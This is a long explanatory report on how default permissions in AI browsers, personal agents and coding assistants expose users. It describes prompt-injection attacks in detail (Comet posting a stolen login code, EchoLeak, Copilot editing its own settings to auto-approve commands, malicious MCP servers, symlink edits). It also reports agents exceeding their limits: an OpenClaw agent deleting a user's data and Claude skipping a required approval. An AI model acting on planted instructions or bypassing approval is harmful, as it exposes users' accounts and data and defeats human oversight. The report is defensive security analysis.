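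Alhindi then replaced the email-reading agent with a simple program that extracts four fields from each invoice, and the instruction reached no agent in another 40 runs. This works for invoices because the office needs only a few fixed fields, but an assistant has to read the text of a letter to summarise it.

A company can also forbid a combination of permissions. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a fixed rule under which an agent that can read a private database loses its permission to send external email or make web requests. A planted instruction cannot override this rule. The rule would also block legitimate work that needs both permissions, such as booking a flight, where the agent has to look up a passport number and send it to the airline.

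### The confused deputy

In these attacks the agent uses permissions it legitimately has. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into using its own authority on the outsider's behalf. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file in which the compiler would put debugging notes. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler was allowed to write there, the operating system let the notes overwrite the billing records.

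Hardy observes that the code for writing the notes was correct when the programmers wrote it, and became wrong later, when they gave the compiler the extra permission. A new default can likewise make an AI assistant's existing features unsafe. For example, summarising web pages is fairly safe until an update signs the assistant in to the user's bank by default.

Hardy's solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have none to give.

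AI agents are harder to fix. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that their decisions are probabilistic and depend on the text they read, that authority passes through a chain of people and programs, and that the attacker's request arrives inside a document or an email. In its example, a user lets an agent summarise invoices. The agent reads a planted payment request and passes it to a finance agent without mentioning that the job was only to read. The payment service then receives a valid credential and pays. Capabilities alone would not stop this if the finance agent is supposed to make payments, just as they did not stop the payments to the attacker in Alhindi's experiment.

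*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable". Because the confusion may never go away, the post recommends limiting what a confused model can do. It suggests that when a model processes information from someone, the model's privileges should drop to that person's. Anna cannot spend the traveller's money, so an assistant that has just read her email could not spend it either. Either the traveller would have to approve the payment, or a part of the system that had not read the email would have to make it.

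### When automation reduces risk

Some software makes people safer by acting without asking. A phone that installs security updates overnight fixes flaws that its owner might have left unpatched for months. The updater accepts files from one publisher, checks that they are genuine, and doesn't need access to the owner's email. An attacker who takes over the publisher could still reach every phone at once. Automatic updates for an agent's add-ons are harder to defend, since the add-ons may come from many publishers and an update can add new abilities.

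Automatic blocking can help too. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email attack on ChatGPT that worked half the time in testing. The company says its models refuse most such attacks. For those that get through, it built a check called Safe Url, designed to detect when the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. The software then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. OpenAI does not say how many transfers the check misses. Blocking something harmless usually causes a delay, which is easier to fix than a leak.

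The updater and the blocker act automatically, but only in the few ways their makers chose in advance. The assistant with the bank login can do many things that nobody considered when granting it access. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) measures this by the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. In one example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody has authorised it to sign a new contract.

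No attacker is involved in that case, and slowing the agent down wouldn't necessarily help, because a manager might approve the renewal without reading it. The danger is authority that nobody has reviewed, whether or not the software asks before acting. An assistant that compares flights all night without asking is probably safer than one that asks before every search but has standing permission to pay.

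## What have the defaults of AI browsers and personal assistants exposed?

In December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised organisations to block AI browsers, web browsers with a built-in assistant that can read pages and act on them. One of its reasons was that "default AI browser settings prioritize user experience over security", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*.

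Gartner was worried that anything an employee views could end up on the servers of the assistant's maker. Its analyst Dennis Xu explains in Computer Weekly that the assistant's features rely on those servers, and he advises employees not to keep highly sensitive information in active tabs while they use the assistant's sidebar. Someone who asks for a summary of a news article while the payroll system is open may also be sharing payroll data.

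Gartner also worried about what an agent might do in accounts where the employee is already signed in. The agent might book the wrong flight, or a fake login page might trick it into giving away a company password. Employees might also tell the browser to complete their security training for them.

Researchers had already found such weaknesses. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the security firm Cato Networks found that an attacker could hide instructions in a link to a genuine website, so checking that the site was real would not protect the user. Xu adds that days after OpenAI launched its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, a critical flaw came to light that could have let outsiders into users' accounts.

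Gartner's claim about defaults is a judgement rather than a measurement. Xu's main example is that many AI browsers retain usage data, which affects privacy but doesn't by itself give an attacker access. Javvad Malik of the security-training company KnowBe4 agreed that the defaults favour convenience, but told Infosecurity Magazine that blanket bans rarely last. He would prefer organisations to assess the AI service behind each browser. Gartner didn't intend a permanent ban for everyone either, and Xu recommends later trials with experienced users on low-risk tasks. Gartner thought some cautious organisations might need to keep the block longer.

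Browser makers have since changed their products, though not always by tightening the defaults. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* lists the safeguards for ChatGPT's agent mode, which drove a remote browser on OpenAI's servers. The agent asked for confirmation before high-impact actions, and on some sites the user had to watch it work. If a site needed a password, the user took over the browser and OpenAI stopped capturing screenshots. On the Enterprise plan, the agent was off until someone in charge of the workspace turned it on.

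Some of the other defaults in OpenAI's agent fit Gartner's description. The remote browser stayed signed in between sessions "for convenience", and OpenAI kept screenshots until the user deleted the conversation. The company advised people to log out when they finished and to avoid requests such as "Check my email and handle everything", which left much of the protection to the user. OpenAI has now withdrawn the agent and directs people to other ChatGPT features, including a cloud browser. Google has limited what the agent in its Chrome browser can reach.

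### How to tell a bad default from a software flaw

If an assistant leaks information while working as its makers intended, the default was probably bad, and a narrower one would have prevented the harm. Other leaks come from ordinary programming mistakes. In those cases, a narrower default might still have limited the damage, unless the mistake bypassed every setting the user had.

A company can often patch a programming mistake within days, but the patch leaves the defaults unchanged, so the next mistake may expose just as much.

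### Comet and Copilot

When a user asked Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to summarize a page, the browser gave the page's text to the model without clearly separating it from the user's request. The assistant could also act on any site where the user was signed in.

In August 2025 Brave, which makes a rival browser, demonstrated an attack on Perplexity's AI browser, Comet. Its researchers hid instructions in a comment on a discussion site and asked Comet to summarise the page. The assistant looked up the test user's email address, fetched a one-time login code from the mailbox, and posted both in a public reply. Perplexity changed Comet after Brave reported the problem, but Brave found the first fix incomplete and, after publishing its findings, said Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with the attack. Brave had a commercial interest in the result, though its demonstration was specific enough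 for Perplexity to act on.

No setting could have made the model reliable at telling a page's text from its user's instructions. But Comet's default gave the model access to the user's signed-in accounts, so the hidden comment could be used to steal a login code. Summarising a page doesn't require access to a mailbox. If Comet had produced summaries without using those accounts, the comment could have spoiled the summary and done little else.

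Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, answers questions by searching a company's emails, documents and chats. By default, the search included emails from outside the company. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed an attack called EchoLeak, in which a stranger sends an employee an email containing planted instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot about a related subject, the search finds the email, even if the employee never clicked on anything. The instructions then cause Copilot to put internal information in the address of an image, and the information leaks when the image loads automatically.

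Aim's email got past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything, and said it knew of no affected customers.

Either of two narrower defaults could have stopped EchoLeak. Copilot could have ignored emails from outside the organization, but this would have made it much less useful, because many questions at work are about messages from customers and suppliers. It could also have refused to load images from addresses that the model had composed. Few users would have noticed, because they rarely need such an image to get an answer.

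### Muse

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. Meta (2026) said Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. A separate program called Sentinel has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse suggests an action, and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user. A permission can cover a single transaction or a limited period.

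Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving them by reflex. Muse therefore lets lower-risk actions go ahead if the user has already authorised them. This is reasonable, but it makes the scope of each authorisation very important.

Muse sold a keyboard for Matt Robb, who had chosen "Allow Always" for his Marketplace messages. Sataua reports that within a day after Robb gave Muse the listing, a buyer he didn't know came to his house late at night. Meta contacted Robb to discuss what had gone wrong. Muse was probably using the permission he had given it. If so, the fault lay in the setting, and Meta had no programming mistake to patch.

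Robb chose "Allow Always", so it wasn't strictly a default, but Meta decided what it would include. One click covered both haggling over a keyboard and telling a stranger where Robb lives. For apps connected to ChatGPT, OpenAI doesn't offer "Always allow" for actions that need additional safety review, which may include sharing sensitive personal information. It's unclear whether ChatGPT would have stopped at a home address in an ordinary sales message, since a seller often needs to give one.

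Muse has also had ordinary software flaws. On 17 September Meta released a Mac version that can read local files, messages, notes and the calendar with the user's permission, and that keeps running after its window is closed. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) describes a flaw in this version that the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed four days later. A malicious program already running in the user's account could change an undocumented setting and capture the token that controls Muse, without needing special permission from macOS. In a demonstration, Wardle used a compromised Muse session to find the location of a linked iPhone.

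Meta removed the setting within a day. Meta's David Singleton stressed that an attacker could not exploit the flaw remotely, since it required a malicious program on the Mac. Wardle confirmed that the patch worked, but pointed out that criminals can trick people into pasting a command that puts such a program on their Mac.

Until the patch fixed the mistake, the potential damage depended on what the user had already let Muse do. Malicious software that takes over an assistant can use the assistant's permissions without requesting its own. A stolen token for an account with nothing connected would have been much less useful to an attacker than one for an account with access to email and a phone. Columbus notes that the flaw did not defeat the protections around Muse's cloud machines.

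Each Muse agent runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to be isolated from everything else on the same hardware. Koebler (2026), in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch*, reports a flaw that could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal databases at Meta. No user default setting would have stopped this, because the attacker would have been a user working from their own account. Only Meta could fix the flaw, and it did so just before the launch.

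Then in November, *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that researchers had found a chain of flaws that could let a single malicious web page expose a user's private chats. A default affects how much such chats reveal, even though the flaws themselves were not settings. Meta advertises that Muse remembers what matters to people and acts on details they have mentioned only once, and the user has to tell it to forget something. An assistant that forgot each task once it was done would have less to leak, but it would also be less able to use earlier details, such as a friend's allergy when planning a dinner party.

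Three sets of flaws in under three months don't show that Muse is less secure than its rivals. People downloaded it more than 2.5 million times in its first 13 days, and a popular new product attracts researchers looking for flaws. Meta also fixed at least one of the flaws before anyone outside the company could use the product.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw had a weaker starting point. Without a sandbox by default, it could reach more or less whatever its owner could reach.

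In early 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email and it began deleting her data. Axios mentions the case among the risks facing Muse. Yue said she had told the agent to confirm with her before acting. No attacker was involved. The agent had permission to delete things, and the only safeguard was her instruction in the conversation. If the software had required a separate permission for deletion, the agent could not have deleted her data even if it forgot or misread that instruction.

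This is one person's experience and doesn't show how often such things happen. But Yue understood the technology far better than most users, so it would be optimistic to expect others to protect themselves by wording their instructions carefully. Because OpenClaw runs on people's own computers, a safer default would reach existing users only when they updated the software.

### Settings that do less than their labels suggest

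A user who does look for the settings may still misunderstand them. This problem came up repeatedly when Michael and Roesner tested the five commercial agents. They set up each agent in a clean environment with a new account and gave it a small permission, such as access to a test mailbox or folder. They then asked it to do tasks under every available setting, revoked the permission and tried again.

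Claude offered three settings for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". It created an email draft without asking, even though the tool was set to "Needs approval", and the browser's log showed that Claude had marked the action as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the result at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

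Someone who chose "Needs approval" would reasonably expect to make the decision themselves, but Michael and Roesner found no way to turn off the automated review except by blocking the tool altogether. The reviewing model's decision may well have been sensible, since an unsent draft does little harm and a user who asks for one probably wants it.

When Claude Cowork asked for permission to delete files in a folder, its warning implied that the permission would end when the user began a new task, but reopening the old task restored it. The only remedies the researchers suggested were to restrict Cowork through the operating system, where possible, or to uninstall it.

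OpenAI was more open about the automated reviewer in its coding agent, Codex. The reviewer had its own switch, off by default, but turning it on applied the reviewer to every tool in the session. ChatGPT's automated check had the opposite effect, making the permission stricter by blocking a harmless test email that imitated a common form of prompt injection.

Some of these findings are already out of date. The remote browser without permission settings went when OpenAI withdrew agent mode, and the cloud browser that replaced it would need a test of its own. In ordinary chats, where ChatGPT had asked about every action, the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. By late August, OpenAI was describing four levels of permission for connected apps:

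| Level | Reading | Making changes |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Asks first | Asks first |
| Allow read actions | Allowed | Asks first |
| Allow low-risk actions | Allowed if low-risk | Allowed if low-risk; otherwise may ask or refuse |
| Allow all actions | Allowed | Allowed where the app supports it |

OpenAI writes that "Allow low-risk actions" applies when no other policy overrides it, which suggests that it is the default. If so, ChatGPT went from asking about everything to a more permissive default in about three months. The standard account-wide menu doesn't offer "Allow all actions", so users can't turn off all prompts for all apps with a single setting.

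The findings about Claude and Cowork may still hold, since Michael and Roesner cite news from as late as September 2026 and mention no fix for either. But their last reported tests of Claude were in July, and Anthropic could have changed both products since then.

### What Muse and Dots allow on first use

OpenAI launched Dots, a set of always-on agents, in September 2026 in response to Muse. Both products start with narrower access than OpenClaw. Each agent has its own computer in the cloud and can use only the services its owner connects, so it doesn't start with every login in the owner's everyday browser.

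| | Muse | Dots |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts it can use | Those the user connects | Those the user connects |
| Memory | Builds up as the person uses it | Starts with what ChatGPT remembers |
| Sending email | Asks first, unless already authorised | Depends on the user's rules and a separate check |
| Buying things | Asks first | User approves with a security check, such as a face or fingerprint scan |
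| Use at work | No central controls for the employer at launch | On by default for eligible Enterprise workspaces since 18 November 2026 |

The most permissive default for an individual is probably the memory in Dots. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot begins with context from ChatGPT's memory. For someone who has used ChatGPT for years, this could include their health, finances and opinion of their boss. The user can turn off the sharing, but Sataua notes that this doesn't automatically delete what the dot has already received. OpenAI says that disconnecting an app from ChatGPT also leaves existing chats, files and memories in place.

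Muse has a permissive default for data too. Axios reports that Meta can use people's queries to its models unless they turn this off, and Meta says people can opt out of having their interactions used for training. This default exposes users' queries to Meta rather than to an attacker. Meta says it doesn't share the conversations with its advertising systems, and it plans a version of Muse that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds.

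Both companies are stricter about actions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules, which let users set their own preferences, and a separate check before a Dot acts. Spending has the firmest limit. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that when OpenAI gave Dots a digital wallet in November, it required the user to review the items, see the total, choose a card and approve the purchase with a security check. The wallet also replaces the card details with a payment token. But OpenAI expects users to delegate more of this process over time, so the limit may be temporary.

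Some specialists think even these defaults require too much trust. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert, told CBS News in *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* that he would love the help but wouldn't give Muse or Dots access to his email, bank details or health records. He believes the companies rushed the products out without enough security. Withholding that access gives users most of the protection of a fail-safe default, but it also prevents the assistant from paying bills or answering email.

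OpenAI's default for companies has become more permissive. ChatGPT's agent mode was off in Enterprise workspaces until someone turned it on, while Dots became available on 18 November unless an administrator opted out. Each employee still has to create a dot and connect apps to it, but employees can now do so in a workspace whose administrator missed the announcement.

Employers may have no setting to change in Muse. Columbus found no administrator's console in Meta's launch documents or in the consumer product, and no way to send Muse's activity records to a company's security software. An employee can install Muse, connect a work mailbox and let it act with the employee's permissions. Columbus's outlet, VentureBeat, connected Muse to a spreadsheet in a personal Google account, and Muse added a row in nine seconds. The test involved no company systems, so it didn't show whether a company's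 defences would have detected the change.

Gartner's advice leaves a gap. A company can stop employees from installing an AI browser on its computers, but Muse runs in Meta's cloud, and employees can set it up on their own phones. Many companies track outside apps through OAuth, the standard behind the "sign in and allow access" page, which creates a record when somebody approves an app. If an employee instead gives Muse an API key, a code that lets one program use another, there is no such record. The security team would have to look for Muse in the logs of the service it connected to, or in the record of who has been issued a key.

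## What have the defaults of AI coding tools exposed?

Unlike Muse, a coding agent usually works on its user's own computer. Tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI run commands, edit files and start other programs with the user's own permissions, according to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*. That computer is often a way into other systems too. Oasis Security's *Open Repo, Get Pwned (Cursor RCE)* (2025) lists cloud keys, access tokens and open sessions with online services among the things a developer's laptop gives access to.

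Coding agents also take some of their settings from the projects they open. A project's files can set which add-ons the agent loads and what it is allowed to do. Teams like this because a new colleague gets the right setup just by downloading the project. But developers also routinely download projects that strangers wrote. In Claude Code, a setting in a project's files generally overrides the same setting in the user's own file, according to Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence*. Some project settings take effect only after the developer trusts the folder, and a few never do. The rest apply without that step, so a developer who has never changed a default may be using settings that a stranger chose.

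Developers often download a project to run it, so a vendor can't simply block everything from strangers the way Microsoft blocked Office macros.

### Trusting a folder

When a coding agent opens an unfamiliar folder, it may first ask whether the user trusts the folder. *TrustFall*, a May 2026 report by Utevsky for the security firm Adversa AI, found that once the user said yes, each of four command-line tools could immediately start MCP servers defined in the project. Such a server is an ordinary program on the developer's computer, so it could read saved access keys and the code of other projects, and send them to an attacker. Because the server started before the AI model had done anything, a safeguard that checks the agent's actions, such as Claude Code's auto mode, would probably have had nothing to check.

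All four tools preselected the answer that trusted the project, so pressing Enter was enough. They differed in what they told the user first:

| Tool | Mentioned MCP servers | Listed each server | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Before version 2.1, Claude Code's dialog gave users more information. It warned that the project's MCP file could run code, and let them trust the folder with the MCP servers turned off. The new dialog asked, "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" It said that Claude Code would be able to read, edit and execute files "here", although an MCP server could read files anywhere in the user's account. Utevsky reports this kind of change only for Claude Code.

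Claude Code was stricter about another project setting that turns off permission prompts, showing a separate red warning with "No, exit" preselected. It showed no second warning when a project approved its own MCP servers, though Utevsky considers this more dangerous because a server can run without the model doing anything. Anthropic replied that the two settings operate on different surfaces, and that the extra warning is an additional layer of defence on one of them.

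Some coding agents run unattended on servers that check each proposed change to a project. Claude Code didn't show a dialog in this setting because nobody is there to answer it. Anthropic's official add-on for this purpose also turned on the project's MCP servers automatically. A stranger who proposed a change could therefore start a program with access to any credentials held by the server running the agent. Utevsky demonstrated this on a test project and reports no real attacks.

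An administrator can block project-defined servers on every machine in a company. But Alex Polyakov, Adversa's chief technology officer, said the firm rarely sees companies do so, according to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*.

Anthropic now writes in its documentation that a downloaded project "can't approve its own servers" in a folder that the user hasn't yet trusted. The same passage implies that approvals stored in the project can count once the user trusts the folder. If so, the gap that Utevsky described is still open. According to a guide by HostTracker, unattended runs also still load a project's servers without asking.

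Gemini CLI had the most informative dialog of the four, but Google's *Trusted Folders* describes the whole feature as off by default. Utevsky saw the dialog, so either he had turned the feature on or the documentation doesn't match the product. If the documentation is right, a user who keeps the default settings never sees the dialog's list of servers.

Approval can also last too long. Mindgard found that approval given once stayed in force after a project's files changed, so an update could make a harmless project dangerous. OpenAI closed the report as informational, and Google called the behaviour intended. Cursor, however, had responded to a similar report in July 2025 with an update. Check Point Research found that any change to an approved MCP configuration, even an added space, then triggered a new approval prompt.

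### Cursor's missing question

Cursor's editor ships with Workspace Trust turned off. This feature, from Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code), stops a project from starting programs until the user trusts it. In September 2025, Oasis Security showed that a project could therefore run a program as soon as a developer opened its folder in Cursor. Cursor's command-line tool, unlike the editor, asks users whether they trust a project.

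Cursor replied that users could turn the feature on and that it would update its security guidance. It already knew about the problem. Imperva's *Cursor’s Magic Comes with a Catch* describes a public report from November 2023 that a maintainer had answered in much the same way.

Cursor says it leaves Workspace Trust off by default because restricted mode, which applies in folders the user doesn't trust, "breaks AI and other features" that people use Cursor for. In September 2026, Cursor's *Agent Security* still listed Workspace Trust as off by default and recommended a basic text editor for untrusted projects. Cursor's *Security and Privacy Hardening* tells organisations to enforce Workspace Trust centrally, but to use restricted mode only for folders they really don't trust.

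This advice helps a developer who already suspects a project, but most people who open a malicious project presumably don't suspect it. Like the optional block on Office macros, the protection depends on someone turning it on.

Some users want to be asked even less often. In a forum request, *--trust for interactive cursor-agent (or auto-trust new workspaces in CLI)*, one asked Cursor for a way to trust every folder under their home directory, because they work in many folders and don't want to click each time.

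### Settings that the agent can rewrite

In 2025 GitHub Copilot's agent in VS Code needed approval by default to run a command, but it could change files in a project without approval, and it saved the changes immediately. One of those files held the project's settings, including an experimental option that turned off every confirmation. The agent could therefore turn on that option itself and then run commands without approval.

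Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* explains how an attacker could use this by planting an instruction in source code or on a web page. The instruction could lead the agent to turn on automatic approval and then run commands on the developer's computer. The demonstration worked on Windows and macOS, and at least two other researchers found the same flaw independently. Embrace The Red reported it to Microsoft on 29 June 2025. Microsoft confirmed it, said it was already tracking the issue, and released a fix in August.

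MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) is the official record of CVE-2025-53773. GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, lists no known exploitation but rates the potential technical impact as total.

A permission system compares each action with stored rules. If the agent can write those rules, anyone who can influence the agent can too, and the system will allow whatever they add. A more accurate check wouldn't help, because the check already applies the rules correctly. Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing records in much the same way. The harmful edit is also easy to miss, since coding agents edit text files all the time.

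Several tools now protect their settings more strictly than other files. Cursor's agent can edit most project files without approval but needs it for configuration files. Claude Code asks for approval before its file tools edit settings files, and it keeps its record of trusted folders in the user's home folder, outside any project.

Moving the file doesn't protect the rules if the agent can reach it another way. Anthropic notes that a shell command the user has approved can still write anywhere the user's account can, unless the user turns on the sandbox for commands. The rules are protected only if the operating system blocks the change, whichever tool the agent uses.

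Even then, other files in the project can be as powerful as the settings. Embrace The Red points to lists of automatic tasks, lists of MCP servers, and the configuration files of other agents that share the folder. A vendor that protects its own agent's configuration files may still let that agent rewrite another vendor's.

A sandbox solves only part of this problem, according to Docker's *Workspace trust*. An agent inside one can change a build script or an editor task, and the developer may later run the altered file outside the sandbox. Docker advises developers to review such files as if they came from an untrusted contributor.

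### A dialog that names the wrong file

A developer who reads every approval prompt can still approve the wrong thing if the prompt is inaccurate. Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026, describes tests of six coding assistants on a project that contained a symbolic link, which looks like a file but leads to another location. The link had the name of an ordinary project settings file but led to a sensitive file elsewhere, such as the list of keys that can log in to the computer. With all six assistants, editing the apparent settings file changed the sensitive one.

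Three of the assistants asked first but showed the link's name instead of the real destination. The other three didn't give the user any chance to refuse beforehand:

| Assistant | What the user saw | Vendor's response by 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Prompt before the edit, with the link's name | Rejected the report |
| Cursor | Prompt before the edit, with the link's name | Fixed |
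| Google Antigravity | Prompt before the edit, with the link's name | Fixed |
| Amazon Q Developer | Offer to undo, after the edit | Fixed |
| Windsurf | Choice to accept or reject, after the edit | Acknowledged, no fix yet |
| Augment | Nothing | Acknowledged, no fix yet |

All six defaults let an assistant change files outside the project. In Claude Code, the model even identified the file in its written reasoning as a configuration file for the command line. The user needed that information, but the prompt read only, "Make this edit to project_settings.json?"

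Anthropic first told Wiz that the case fell outside its threat model, the set of attacks it commits to defending against, because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. On 7 July it added that Claude Code had warned about symbolic links since version 2.1.32, released nine days before Wiz's report. Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected, and says that versions from 2.1.173 show the real destination. Both accounts could be true if the early warning missed the case Wiz tested, but nobody has confirmed this. Wiz has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a product that detects such links, but Amazon, Google and Cursor evidently considered the problem real enough to fix.

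### Does trusting a folder mean accepting the risk?

Anthropic answered Adversa similarly, saying that a user who chooses "Yes, I trust this folder" consents to the project's whole configuration, so anything the configuration starts afterwards is working as designed. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports that GitHub used a related argument when it declined to fix an attack on Copilot, which it thought Workspace Trust should handle.

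This argument has some merit. A developer who trusts a project will often build it and run its tests, and both can run the project's code on the developer's machine. A clearer warning about MCP servers wouldn't protect that developer from a malicious project. Vendors also need to limit what they are responsible for, or they would have to treat every consequence of running a stranger's code as a flaw in their own product. Utevsky doesn't dispute Anthropic's right to set that limit at the trust dialog, but he objects that the dialog doesn't tell users what they are agreeing to.

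But many people open a project without meaning to run it. They might want the agent to explain the code or check whether it is safe, and they have to answer the trust question before it can help. They could reasonably take "trust this folder" to cover what the agent does with the files inside it. It is much less obvious that saying yes also lets another program read the rest of the computer. Claude Code's older dialog made this clear and let users decline the servers while keeping the agent.

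The argument is weakest for GhostApproval, where the user approved an edit to one file and the tool edited another. The user's trust in the folder doesn't change this, because the second file was outside it.

Unattended runs are also a problem for the argument, because nobody sees the dialog. Whoever set up the server arguably accepted the risk of letting an agent work on strangers' changes, but may not have known that Anthropic's add-on would also start the strangers' programs.

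Anthropic's design suggests that it doesn't treat trust in a folder as consent to everything. At the time of TrustFall, Claude Code ignored several settings when they came from a project, even one the user had trusted. Utevsky also counts three earlier flaws involving project settings that Anthropic had fixed since October 2025. One let a project redirect traffic between Claude Code and Anthropic to an attacker.

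So it is reasonable to hold users responsible for code they choose to run after accepting a trust dialog. It is much less reasonable for programs that the tool starts by itself, and hardly reasonable at all for an action that the tool has misdescribed. The vendor is also far better placed to prevent the harm, because it can change a preselected answer once for everybody, while each developer would have to learn what an MCP server is and inspect every project for one.

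### A safe first opening

Since December 2025, the code editor Zed has opened new projects in a Restricted Mode by default. Until the user trusts a project, Zed doesn't apply the project's settings, start its MCP servers, or install the code-analysis programs it specifies. IBM's *Workspace trust* describes a similar safe mode for its coding assistant, Bob, which also asks before every tool call. Gemini CLI does much the same in untrusted folders, but only if the user has turned the feature on.

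In both Bob and Gemini CLI, the assistant can keep working in a project that the user hasn't trusted, which weakens Cursor's reason for leaving Workspace Trust off.

A safe tool would start in such a mode when it first opened an unknown project, without asking the user anything. The agent could read and search the project's files and answer questions about them. It couldn't run commands, edit files, use the developer's access keys, or send anything anywhere except to the model's own service. Instructions planted in the project might still produce a misleading summary, but they couldn't do much more. Codex already does part of this. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the tool has blocked the use of credentials in untrusted projects since August.

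If the user wanted the project's add-ons, the tool would list every program the project is set to start, with its exact command, and preselect "no" for each. It would store the answers where the agent can't change them, and ask again if a program's definition changed. On an unattended server, it would treat no answer as a refusal and start only the programs an administrator had already approved.

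Before any edit, the tool would find the file's real location, show it to the user, and wait for a decision. It would refuse edits outside the project unless the user had separately allowed them. On 30 October 2026, Anthropic added an optional setting to Claude Code that makes its file-editing tools refuse such edits in every permission mode. That setting could be on by default for unknown projects.

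Running the project's code would be a separate decision. Oasis Security suggests opening unknown projects in a disposable container or virtual machine, where a malicious program would have little to steal.

A restricted mode with no prompts would slow developers down the first time they needed a project's add-ons, but it shouldn't bother someone who is only reading code. Bob lets people who work in many folders trust a parent folder and everything below it. This saves clicks, but Bob will also trust a stranger's project that the developer later downloads into that folder.

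## Do confirmation prompts protect users, and which are worth keeping?

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks.

Many users have also chosen to see fewer prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions that control a computer directly. In June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing such commands. Anthropic says 5% allow any command, and another 43% allow anything run through a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data. Both figures seem to be shares of all active users. If so, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote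 one broad enough to make the prompts largely ineffective. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making an automated reviewer the default, so it had a reason to present prompts unfavourably. The figures also cover only one product, which is for developers. Even so, the users they describe don't seem to value being asked.

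### What an approval rate can show

Many users may well click through prompts by reflex, as Anthropic suggests, but the 97% approval rate it cites is weak evidence of this by itself. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, only 0.1 percentage points fewer than someone who approves every prompt without reading it.

Real users refuse about 30 requests in 1,000, many more than a perfect reviewer would. They might refuse a harmless command because they've changed their mind or want the agent to try something else, and still approve the dangerous one.

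The figure for plans is ambiguous too, since a developer who rejects a plan may just want a different design. But it shows that people don't agree to everything an agent proposes. A plan is written in ordinary language, and developers see it before the agent has done the work, when changing course is easy.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompts showed a command without showing what it would do to the files. People who suffer no damage don't file reports, so we can't use these numbers to estimate how risky either situation is. To find out whether people catch dangerous requests, researchers have to plant some in a test.

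### The planted command

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Approving the dangerous command had no effect, because the experiment changed only the text of the prompt.

The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, while Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89%. The gap grew as sessions went on because the testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% for commands early in a session to about 5% for those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat.

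In this study, adding a person to the reviewer would have been only slightly safer than using the reviewer alone. The reviewer missed 116 commands, and testers refused only six of those, which would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116.

The 13.6% figure could be too low because the testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They had no files of their own to lose and may have assumed that nothing there could do real harm. They also knew the project less well than its owner would, so an odd command may have looked less odd. But the figure could also be too high, because people who know they're being evaluated may take more care than usual, and a real attacker would try to make the command look ordinary.

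The fall from 17% to 5% looks like approval fatigue, the decline in attention when people have to approve many actions. But Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when the command would appear, so some of the fall could be because testers who click quickly were more likely than careful ones to reach their fiftieth prompt.

### Yan's simulated day

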